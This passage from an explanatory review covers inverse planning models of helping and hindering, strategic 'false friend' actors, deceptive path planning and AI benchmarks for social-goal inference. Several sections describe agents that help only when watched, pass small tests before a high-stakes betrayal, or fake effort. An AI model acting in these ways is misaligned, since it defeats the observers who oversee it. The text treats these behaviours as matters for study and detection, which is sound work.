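An observer who sees the actor clear the path faces the same problem in reverse. The actor may want to use the path itself, which saves it a detour worth 1. It may want the recipient to go to the flower and leave the tree free, which is worth 1.5. It may have an audience whose approval is worth 2 if it clears the path and whose disapproval takes away 2 if it blocks it. Or it may be a hinderer that thinks the recipient wants the tree. The table again adds one explanation at a time:

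| Explanation added | P(helping) after one clear | P(explanation) after one clear | What would separate it from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | – | – |
| Own use of the path | 0.45 | 0.41 | Whether it clears a path it will never use |
| Wants the recipient elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.47 | Whether it clears the path when the tree is gone |
| Approval | 0.38 | 0.50 | Whether it clears the path when it believes nobody is watching |
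| Mistaken hostility | 0.43 | 0.43 | What it does after learning the recipient's goal |
| All four | 0.17 | – | – |

The first three tests remove the selfish reason for helping and leave the recipient's need in place. If the actor still helps, it probably has a positive ρ. The original act may have been both selfish and kind, so the tests don't require the observer to choose between the two.

### Actors that choose what the observer will believe

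Approval differs from the other selfish motives because it gives the actor a reason to think about the observer. Chandra and colleagues built a program that takes the observer into account when animating characters. It chooses each character's actions according to what an inverse planner would infer from them, so they call the method "inverse inverse planning". In their introductory example, a baby can reach a cupcake quickly by a route that also leads towards some candy. An actor playing the baby might take a slower route that makes it obvious the baby has chosen the cupcake.

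An ordinary planner has no reason to make this kind of detour. A helper's best plan is the one that gets the recipient what it wants with the least effort. When the recipient can manage alone, that plan is to keep out of its way, which is also what an indifferent actor does. This is why the helpful robot in the earlier example, with the cheese already on its tile, looked indifferent.

To make the help visible, Chandra and colleagues gave each possible animation a score:

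score = sum over turns t of P(ρ > 0 | everything shown up to turn t)

The inverse planning model acts as a simulated viewer and provides the probability. The program samples 500 starting positions and extends each one move at a time, always choosing the move that most increases the score. It also decides whether each of the cheese's unreliable moves succeeds, with a penalty if the success rate strays from 60 per cent. Other terms in the score keep the characters looking rational. In the resulting animation, the cheese sets off towards pink, and the robot pushes it there and steps back. For hindering, the program has the robot pen the cheese in a corner without ever stepping on the tile the cheese wants, so viewers can't suppose that the robot wanted the tile for itself.

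The same method can produce a false friend, a robot that seems to help and then hinders. The score rewards the probability that the robot is helping during the first half of the animation, and the probability that it is hindering during the second half. The robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against the wall. The simulated viewer's model does not include pretence, so it can explain the early pushes only as part of the route to the wall, as mistakes, or as the actions of a robot whose goal later changed.

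Chandra and colleagues tested the method on 98 people recruited online. They made 20 animations each of helping, hindering and indifference with their program, and the same number with an ordinary planner. Each person saw a random selection and said whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that it was unclear. The table gives the average percentage of viewers who chose the intended answer:

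| Intended relationship | Inverse inverse planning | Ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73 | 6 |
| Hindering | 62 | 29 |
| Indifference | 73 | 75 |

The paper's introduction reports that viewers in one study were nine times more likely to recognise the relationship, but these averages don't give that figure. Recognition rose about twelvefold for helping and twofold for hindering, and did not rise for indifference. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the ordinary planner started from random positions while the program could pick the most promising of 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better situations rather than more expressive actions. A fairer baseline would have let the ordinary planner choose its starting position too.

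In a second study, 35 people compared pairs of animations in which a hopping figure dragged a box up a hill. Some figures were mimes that struggled with a light box as though it were heavy. Shown a mime and an honest figure with an equally light box, 96 per cent thought the mime's box was heavier. When the honest figure's box really was five times as heavy, 69 per cent still chose the mime's. An actor can therefore fake effort, which inverse planning treats as evidence of how much the actor cares, and can fake inability the same way.

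### Hindering while appearing to help

An observer who faces a strategic actor has to add another candidate to the list, an actor that means to hinder and wants to look helpful. Wu and colleagues give such an actor a "presentational goal" alongside its social one. In the notation used here, with κ for how much the actor values the impression it makes:

R_actor = ρ × R_recipient + κ × P(the recipient believes that the actor is helping) − c_actor

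A false friend has a negative ρ and a positive κ. In one scene, blue walks to a box and picks it up as if to clear red's path, then puts it back. Red has to turn back and runs out of time.

The worked example shows how complete the disguise can be. Suppose a false friend has ρ = −1, and the impression it makes is worth 4 if it clears the path, 2 if it stays and nothing if it blocks. Its action values are then:

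- clear: −2 − 0.5 + 4 = 1.5
- stay: −1 + 2 = 1
- block: 0 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5

These are the values of a genuine helper with ρ = 1. The clears rule out an open hinderer, but an observer who began by thinking that there were 49 genuine helpers for every false friend would keep that estimate after any number of clears.

To separate the two, the observer needs a situation in which keeping up the disguise costs more than it is worth, or one in which the actor sees no need for it. In the next table, the first three rows multiply the recipient's gains while the value of the impression stays the same. In the last, the actor believes that nobody will find out what it did:

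| Situation | P(clear), helper | P(clear), false friend | Odds of helper against false friend after one clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes, watched | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 to 1 |
| Double stakes, watched | 0.95 | 0.21 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Triple stakes, watched | 0.99 | 0.01 | 75 to 1 |
| Original stakes, unwatched | 0.72 | 0.01 | 55 to 1 |

The example covers only a single turn. An actor that plans further ahead is harder to detect, because if it expects a chance to do serious damage later, it has a reason to pass every smaller test until then. Help at low stakes is therefore poor evidence of what the actor will do when the stakes are high. A test is also weaker if the actor expects it, because the actor knows that the impression it makes will matter more than usual.

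Some evidence suggests that people relax once they feel sure of the impression they have made. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Taking others for granted*, modelled presentational goals as trying to narrow the gap between what a partner believes and what the actor wants them to believe. Participants tended to stop signalling good intentions and serve their own goals when they thought their partner already trusted them. They also acted more selfishly when the partner seemed unlikely to change their mind. An observer might therefore learn more about an actor once the observer appears to have reached a firm opinion. However, these participants were putting their own interests first, and a hostile actor might keep up a good impression for longer.

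In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues showed 24 scenes to 150 people, 50 of whom judged blue's intention. Blue was helping in eight scenes, openly hindering in eight, and hindering while trying to look helpful in the other eight. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.94. Some participants remarked on how craftily blue had led red to expect help. But people judged each scene only after seeing all of it, by which point blue had usually revealed its intention, so the experiment didn't measure how many were fooled halfway through.

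The β that best fitted the intention judgements was 1.8 in the first experiment and 1.2 in the second. The lower value would make sense if people draw weaker conclusions from each action of a devious agent, and their ratings were slightly closer to "unsure" in the second experiment. However, picking up a box also carried a smaller penalty in that experiment, so the two values aren't strictly comparable.

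*Action understanding with presentational goals* (Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, 2026) also allows for actors that want to seem hostile rather than kind. Participants inferred an actor's social goal, its presentational goal and the impression it wanted to give, all from the same behaviour. An extended inverse planning model matched these inferences better than models based on visible features. An observer who allows for such actors has to doubt apparent hindrance as well, since a friendly actor may hinder someone to look tough to somebody else.

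### Where the regress stops

An actor that knows an observer suspects pretence will drop the easy gestures that no longer convince anyone and choose help that a suspicious observer would still think sincere. The observer can anticipate this too, and each can keep adjusting to the other without end.

Wu and colleagues cut this off with four levels of reasoning:

| Level | Agent | What it takes into account |
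|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recipient | Only the physical world |
| 1 | Actor | A level 0 recipient, which it helps or hinders |
| 2 | Recipient | The likely intentions of a level 1 actor |
| 3 | Actor | The beliefs of a level 2 recipient, which it can manipulate |

The level 2 recipient is easy to deceive because it assumes that the actor is at level 1, where nobody has a presentational goal. Outside observers can do better if they consider that the actor may be at level 3. Ullman and colleagues modeled only the first level of this hierarchy, so their model can't represent an actor that manages its reputation.

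Research on deceptive planning makes similar simplifications. The agent usually wants to hide its destination from an observer, who is often modeled as an inverse planner. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), the observer expects the agent to take roughly the most efficient path to its goal, and a parameter sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) states that the observer doesn't know the agent may be trying to trick her, and notes that an agent that cares only about hiding its goal may simply do nothing. A hinderer can do this whenever its victim needs help, because withholding help looks like indifference.

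An agent can deceive by acting as well as by doing nothing. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, divides deceptive strategies into two groups. In the first, the agent chooses actions that have high value under several goals, so the observer can't tell which goal it has. In the second, the agent acts out a false goal, which often means giving up some real reward for a time but has a stronger and more lasting effect. The robot that stands on a contested tile would be using the first strategy if it meant to hinder, and the false friend uses the second.

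An actor one level above the observer can exploit any fixed cut-off. Adding a level to the observer leaves it open to an actor one level higher still, and each new level requires solving all the planning problems below it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes anomaly detection as a defence. The observer could then notice that an actor's behaviour fits none of the actors it can imagine, without having to work out what the actor is trying to do. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies repeated encounters with an observer that learns, where a trick that works once may not work again.

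The regress matters less when pretence requires real sacrifice. If only effective help at some sacrifice will convince the observer, a false friend has to provide it, and the recipient is as well off as with a real friend until that help stops. The remaining danger is that the actor will betray the recipient at a last, high-stakes opportunity, when it no longer needs its reputation.

### Choosing situations that reveal the goal

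An observer who can influence the situation doesn't have to wait for the actor to give itself away. To compare two goals, the observer can look for the state S in which the actions will separate them most, on average:

expected change in log-odds = sum over A of P(A | S, G₁) × log [P(A | S, G₁) ÷ P(A | S, G₂)]

This is the average amount that one turn adds to the log-odds of G₁ if G₁ is the actor's goal. For a genuine helper compared with a false friend, it is 0 at the original stakes, 1.3 at double stakes, 4.3 at triple stakes, and 2.8 at the original stakes with nobody watching. One turn at triple stakes therefore gives more evidence on average than three at double stakes, while no number of turns at the original stakes can distinguish the two while someone is watching.

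Inverse reinforcement learning theory supports changing the situation rather than watching for longer. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that behaviour in a single task isn't enough to identify a reward, because infinitely many rewards would produce the same behaviour. Across all possible tasks, however, two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour only if they differ by a constant, which makes no practical difference. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the agent's choices follow a softmax rule.

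That theorem requires the observer to know exactly how the agent behaves in both environments, and the agent's reward must be the same in both. For a strategic agent that values its reputation, the second condition holds only if the state includes whether the agent is being watched. Otherwise, when the agent acts differently because its audience has changed, the observer will mistakenly infer that its goals have changed.

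Several lines of work turn this into a method. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes an observer that acts to reduce its uncertainty about the actor's goal. It also describes earlier work in which the observer changes the environment so that the actor reveals its goal sooner. In the maze, the observer might add a second flower where a selfish actor could take it without depriving the recipient. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) has a leader set incentives so that agents of different hidden types behave differently. One of its examples is an organisation that wants its monitoring to distinguish ordinary employees from malicious intruders.

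Some situations are informative even though nobody arranged them to be. When the student in the study by Baker and colleagues walked straight to the nearest food truck, viewers learned that he liked it but little about how he ranked the other two. When he first walked round the building to see what was parked there, they could rank all three, because he had made an extra effort to find out and then acted on what he saw. Similarly, an actor that goes out of its way to find out what the recipient wants shows that it cares about the answer, but the observer has to see what it does next to tell whether it means to help.

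## How well do AI systems recognise helping and hindering?

In the maze studies, researchers wrote out every wall, position and move for the inverse planner. An AI system that works among people gets a video or a conversation instead, and has to identify the agents, objects and actions before it can infer who is helping whom. Researchers have used physics simulators and, more recently, language models to interpret such scenes.

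PHASE, the benchmark by Netanyahu and colleagues whose reward formula appeared earlier, contains 500 animations of 10 to 25 seconds each. Two agents move around a walled space and can grab and carry objects, while a physics engine simulates the forces and collisions. The agents differ in size and strength, and each sees only a cone of space in front of it. Each agent either has one of 14 physical goals, such as moving a particular object to a landmark, or aims to help or hinder the other agent. In one animation, a weak green agent struggles with a pink object until a red agent helps move it. In another, the red agent takes the object away.

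A program has to name the agents' goals and classify their relation as friendly, adversarial or neutral. These categories are broader than helping and hindering, so a program can classify a relation correctly without recognising either. "Friendly" includes two agents carrying something that both want moved, and "adversarial" includes two agents that want the same object in different places.

### Simulating each explanation

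The sampler that Netanyahu and colleagues built for PHASE, SIMPLE, tests an explanation by acting it out. Each hypothesis H specifies both agents' goals, social weights and strengths. SIMPLE gives these to a planner and a physics engine, simulates the whole scene, and compares the result with the video:

P(observed motion | H) = exp(−β × sum over t of the distance between the observed and simulated states at t)

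This β, unlike the softmax β, sets how heavily the program penalises a mismatch between the agent's motion and the simulation's. Suppose an agent can walk round a wall on either side with equal effort, so softmax gives each route a probability of one half. The agent goes right, the simulation goes left, and they are 2 units apart for ten steps, which makes the total distance 20. With β = 0.1, the likelihood is 0.14, compared with 1 for a perfect match, although the agent made no mistake. Conversely, an agent that stops just short of its landmark has failed to reach its goal, but still gets a high likelihood because its motion closely matches the simulation.

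Simulating all of the roughly 4,000 combinations of goals and strengths would take too long, so SIMPLE starts with 15 guesses based on visible cues. It treats a goal as more likely if the scene ends close to that goal, or much closer than it began. A small neural network estimates each agent's strength from its speed and acceleration. There is no useful cue for the social weights, so SIMPLE starts with −1, 0 and 1 equally likely.

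It then improves the guesses in six rounds. In each round, it simulates every guess and picks a short stretch of the video, favouring stretches where the simulation matched the video least. It then proposes a new explanation from the cues in that stretch alone. This helps because a hindering actor may be holding its victim in place by the end of the video, so that only the opening seconds show where the victim was trying to go.

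Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a new explanation is always kept if it scores at least as well as the old one, and a worse one is sometimes kept so that the search doesn't get stuck. The standard rule divides by the probability of proposing the new explanation, so that explanations favoured by the cues get no extra advantage. The formula in the paper multiplies by this probability, which would count the cues twice. Finally, SIMPLE weights the 15 explanations by their likelihoods and adds up the weights of those that agree about a goal or relation.

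Netanyahu and colleagues tested it on 100 videos, 80 of which had layouts that did not appear in the training set:

| | Goals correct | Relations correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SIMPLE | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Neural network that reads the motion as a sequence | 0.405 | 0.77 |
| Neural network that links the agents in a graph | 0.485 | 0.61 |

With only 100 videos, SIMPLE's lead of 0.11 on relations is about two standard errors, so its exact size is uncertain. Its lead on goals is far too large to be due to chance.

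However, SIMPLE had a big advantage because the same kind of planner and physics engine had generated the videos. It therefore had an accurate model of how these agents make decisions, which the networks had to learn from 320 training videos. The result is good evidence that inverse planning works when its model of planning is right, but much weaker evidence about agents that plan differently. Malik and Isik's later graph network also predicted people's judgements of these animations much better than the two networks in the table, so those two don't show how well the visual approach can do.

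Netanyahu and colleagues also asked three people to control the agents in 100 matching scenes. Viewers identified the relation correctly in 92% of these videos, compared with 99% of the synthetic ones, so the human-controlled agents were harder to read. The accuracy reported for SIMPLE comes from the easier, synthetic videos.

### Adding a language model

SIMPLE needs a simulator for every new kind of scene. A language model can replace much of the work of building one by describing the scene, listing possible goals, and estimating how likely an action would be under each goal. Bayes' rule then combines the estimates.

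Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested this arrangement on a task with no social goals. Someone walks between rooms, choosing between a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. They go far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turn back and eat at the Chinese one. As with the food trucks, the best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

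OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied 20 possible explanations and estimated how likely each move was under each one. Using these estimates, inverse planning gave the correct explanation a posterior of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when estimating the posterior directly, and the best of three more elaborate prompting methods reached 11.9 per cent. Two of those methods raised the probability that the person liked Chinese food best, apparently because that was where the person ended up.

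*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to helping and hindering. Its benchmark has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions between two people in a simulated household. A video shows part of each interaction and a text supplies the rest, so a program has to combine them. A third of the questions are about social goals. In one, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet, where he finds nothing. The program has to decide whether, if Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, she is helping, hindering or indifferent.

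The "if" rules out the possibility that Jessica was a mistaken helper. Each question fixes some of the unknowns in this way and asks about another, so that the answer is unambiguous. A program can therefore score well without being able to tell a hinderer from a mistaken helper on its own.

Their method, LIMP, works in three stages. A model that can process video lists what each person does and says, and GPT-4o combines this list with the text. If the video model reports only that someone "grabs some object", GPT-4o can infer from the conversation that the object was juice. This raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4 to 86.6 per cent. Next, GPT-4o turns each possible answer into a full hypothesis about the actor's beliefs, its social goal and what it thinks the other person wants. Finally, GPT-4o estimates the probability of everything the actor does or says under each hypothesis:

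P(H | scene) ∝ P(H) × product over turns of P(action | earlier events, H) × P(utterance | earlier events, H)

In one scene, the actor puts a potato in the fridge and later tells the other person that it is there. GPT-4o assigns this remark a low likelihood if the actor means to hinder, so the remark is evidence against hindering.

LIMP answered 67.7 per cent of the social-goal questions correctly and 76.6 per cent of all questions. GPT-4o, working directly from video frames and text, scored 39.6 per cent on the social-goal questions and 50.6 per cent overall. Guessing among three options would give 33 per cent. Better perception accounts for little of the difference between LIMP and GPT-4o. Even with a correct list of actions, GPT-4o scored 53.2 per cent overall, and LIMP without the inverse planning stage scored 55.3 per cent.

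Shi and colleagues suggest that language models are better at generating behaviour from a goal than at inferring a goal from behaviour. A model can write a convincing lie for a character who wants to mislead someone, but may fail to recognise the same lie in a story. The models they tested did worst when the actor was hindering. Inverse planning uses the models' stronger ability, since they only have to predict what an actor with a given goal would do.

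As with PHASE, the test may favour the method a little. A system that included language models generated the dialogue in MuMA-ToM, and LIMP uses a language model to judge how likely each remark is. Remarks that one language model helped to write may be easier for another to predict than real people's remarks.

### Choosing the model automatically

LIMP always considers the same three mental variables. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the program choose which variables to include. It starts with the smallest model that could answer the question, and uses only the latest event. The language model proposes values for each unknown, such as what an agent has seen or believes, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program then scores the result:

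U = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

Entropy is high when the program's inference is uncertain, and here α is the penalty for each extra variable. If U is too low, the program adds another variable or an earlier event and tries again.

In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and the question is whether she believes they are fresh. The initial model leaves out what she does next and gives both answers a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so U is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The program therefore adds her goal and actions to the model. She is arranging the roses in a bouquet, which suggests that she thinks they are fresh.

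This threshold is fairly easy to meet. With a penalty of 0.04, the program would accept a two-way answer once one option reached about 64 per cent. A more serious problem is that U rewards confidence instead of correctness. If a model leaves out an innocent explanation of apparent hindrance, it may assign a very high probability to hostility, and the program will then stop looking for other explanations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes fails to identify which variables matter.

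AutoToM scored 81.4 per cent on MuMA-ToM, better than LIMP. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, it scored 84.0 per cent, so automatic selection lowered accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* improves the estimates of action probabilities instead. Training a very large language model on household behaviour is expensive, so the method trains a small one and transfers what it learned:

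P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) ÷ P_small, untrained(action)

If training doubles the probability that the small model gives to an action, the large model's probability for that action also doubles before rescaling. The test was MMToM-QA, a benchmark about one person looking for things in an apartment, with no helping or hindering. The method scored 81.3 per cent, 4.6 percentage points above the best earlier method, while people scored 93.0 per cent.

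### The scores in 2026

More recent results have closed most of the gap with people on MuMA-ToM. The table combines figures from Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, with the overall score that *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports for its method, PDDL-Mind. All scores are percentages:

| Method | Language model | Social goals | All questions |
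|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| Language model alone | GPT-4o | 57.0 | 63.6 |
| Language model alone | GPT-5.4 | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| LIMP | GPT-4o | 67.7 | 76.6 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| PDDL-Mind | GPT-4o | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 89.0 | 94.6 |

GPT-4o scores higher here than in the original study, probably because it received a written summary of the video and text instead of the video itself. It got the same score in AutoToM's tests, which used the same kind of summary.

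Liao and colleagues' method, PIP-ToM, adds a check to inverse planning. For each agent, it records only what that agent saw, heard or did. It then compares each possible answer with the relevant evidence and uses the result to raise or lower the probabilities in the underlying model. PDDL-Mind translates the story into a formal planning language and checks that every action was possible in the situation it has recorded. Without this check, PDDL-Mind's overall score drops from 88.8 to 79.6 per cent.

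Across all questions, the best program now scores about as well as people. On social goals, people remain slightly ahead of PDDL-Mind, but the human score is imprecise. Eighteen people answered 90 questions between them, with three answers per question. If the question types were equally common, about 90 of those answers were on social goals, and people's true accuracy could be between about 88 and 98 per cent. GPT-5.4 on its own is probably still worse than people. It is the newest model in the comparison, but developers have since released stronger ones.

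Using a newer language model can also provide much of the improvement that came from inverse planning. GPT-5.4 alone does about as well on social goals as GPT-4o with PIP-ToM, and adding PIP-ToM to GPT-5.4 raises its score by only 4.3 points. PIP-ToM helps much more on MMToM-QA, which requires inferring a goal from a long sequence of actions. There, it raises GPT-5.4's accuracy on the goal questions from 49.7 to 91.3 per cent.

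Inverse planning can also make a weak language model less accurate. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 48.3 per cent on MuMA-ToM by itself and 37.8 per cent as part of AutoToM. AutoToM multiplies many estimates together, so their errors can compound. The same model scored 85.1 per cent with PIP-ToM, which suggests that organising the evidence mattered more than model size.

Liao and colleagues also tested PIP-ToM with parts removed. Its social-goal score fell from 84.3 to 67.7 when GPT-4o no longer matched the evidence to each answer, but barely changed, to 84.7, when the program stopped tracking what each agent knew. Knowledge often distinguishes a hinderer from a mistaken helper, but tracking it probably made little difference here because the questions about social goals already state what the actor knew.

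When a question states that the speaker knows where the object is, a simple rule is often enough to answer it. *UserHarness* (2026) treats directions to the correct place as evidence of helping and directions away from it as evidence of hindering. A program that follows this rule doesn't need to compare goals by how well they explain the speaker's behaviour. High scores on these questions are therefore good evidence that programs can follow who said what and where things were, but weaker evidence that they could recognise hindrance without being told what the actor knew.

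Multiple-choice options also make the task easier for programs. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers had tested LIMP only on multiple-choice questions. The correct goal is always among the options, so the program can't fail by leaving it out. The options also exclude mixed motives, such as when an actor wants the magazine for itself and also dislikes Kevin.

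Written summaries also leave out anything people might perceive directly from movement. In 2025, *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* tested models on displays that show moving people only as dots. Their average scores on social interactions ranged from about 28 to 50 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. The test didn't cover helping or hindering, and newer models may do better, but it measures whether models can recognise an interaction from movement without a written description.

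### What happened to β

Systems still use the softmax β when the language model only reads the scene or suggests possible actions and a planning model calculates the action values. The program that Ying and colleagues used for game-show stories and the model of relationships by Chen and colleagues both work this way.

In LIMP, AutoToM and the restaurant model, the language model estimates the probabilities directly, so there are no action values for β to multiply. The training method in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* has a parameter called β, but it controls how strongly training separates good actions from bad ones.

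Assumptions about reliability still matter, though. One wrong direction will count heavily against helping if a language model estimates that a helper gives correct directions 99 per cent of the time, but much less if it estimates 70 per cent. If the actor is a confused toddler, the observer can only describe the toddler to the program and hope that the estimates change by the right amount.

An observer could put the control back by raising each probability to a power λ and rescaling:

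P_λ(A | H) = P(A | H)^λ ÷ (sum of P(A′ | H)^λ over all available actions A′)

If the original probabilities follow softmax with inverse temperature β, the new ones follow softmax with inverse temperature λ × β, so setting λ = 0.5 would halve the assumed reliability. The observer could choose λ by testing the program on actors whose goals are known. LIMP's formula uses the language model's probabilities unchanged, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

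This adjustment requires a list of the available actions, which some of these systems don't use. In PIP-ToM, each score comes from a language model's answer to a two-way question, so the scores for different actions don't have to add up to 1. Suppose an actor's only possible move is to push a boulder out of the way. Under softmax, the push has a probability of 1 whatever the actor's goal, so it is no evidence about that goal. A language model might score the push at 0.9 for a helper and 0.6 for an indifferent actor, and the observer would then favour helping by 3 to 2. PIP-ToM avoids this error only if the language model's scores reflect the actor's lack of choice. Gelpí and colleagues avoid it in their second study by rescaling the probabilities of the available actions to add up to 1.

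### Acting on the inference

A robot that works alongside others needs to predict what they will do next and decide how to respond, as well as classify them. PHASE tests prediction by showing a program the first five seconds of an animation and having it predict the movements in the next five. SIMPLE's average error was 3.84, compared with 7.02 and 7.08 for two neural networks. All three did worse when the agents were friendly or adversarial than when they acted independently. SIMPLE's error, for example, rose from 3.39 to 4.14. A social agent's next move depends on another agent's, so any error about one affects the prediction for both.

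In Tejwani and colleagues' watering-can scenario, the yellow robot changed its plan once it recognised help or hostility. A less certain robot has to weigh the possible mistakes against each other.

Suppose the recipient from the worked example is a robot. It can rely on the actor to clear the next obstacle, go the long way alone, or guard against the actor by keeping it away from the path. The table gives the robot's payoffs:

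| Response | Actor is helping | Actor is indifferent | Actor is hindering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on it | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Go alone | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot multiplies each payoff by the probability of the corresponding goal and adds up each row. With β = 2 and equal priors, the expected payoffs after one action by the actor are:

| The actor's action | Rely on it | Go alone | Guard |
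|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.24 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Block | −2.24 | −0.52 | 0 |

The robot should therefore cooperate after a clear, go alone after the actor stays put, and guard after a block. In this example the best response follows the most probable goal, but a larger possible loss can change that. After one clear, the probability of hindering is only 1.4 per cent, but if the robot could lose more than about 94 to a hostile actor, instead of 3, it would do better to go alone.

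This limit depends strongly on β. At β = 1, helping is still the most probable goal after one clear, but hindering has a probability of 8 per cent, so the robot should stop relying on the actor once the possible loss exceeds about 12. If the robot assumes β = 2 when the actor's true β is 1, it will accept possible losses nearly eight times as large as it should. A language model whose probabilities are too extreme would cause the same mistake.

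Benchmark accuracy can't reveal this problem because it measures only whether the top answer is correct. A program that gives hindering a probability of 8 per cent and one that gives it 1.4 per cent get the same mark if both answer "helping". For a robot that has to decide whom to trust, a test should also check how often actors are hindering when the program estimates an 8 per cent chance that they are.

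Too much caution can also prevent cooperation. The erratic helper described earlier has a true β of 0.5. A robot that assumes β = 2 and judges each action separately would guard against this helper every time it blocked the path by mistake. If the helper is also trying to infer the robot's goals, it may mistake the guarding for hindrance and start to guard as well. Two agents that both want to cooperate could then stop doing so because each overestimates how reliably the other acts.
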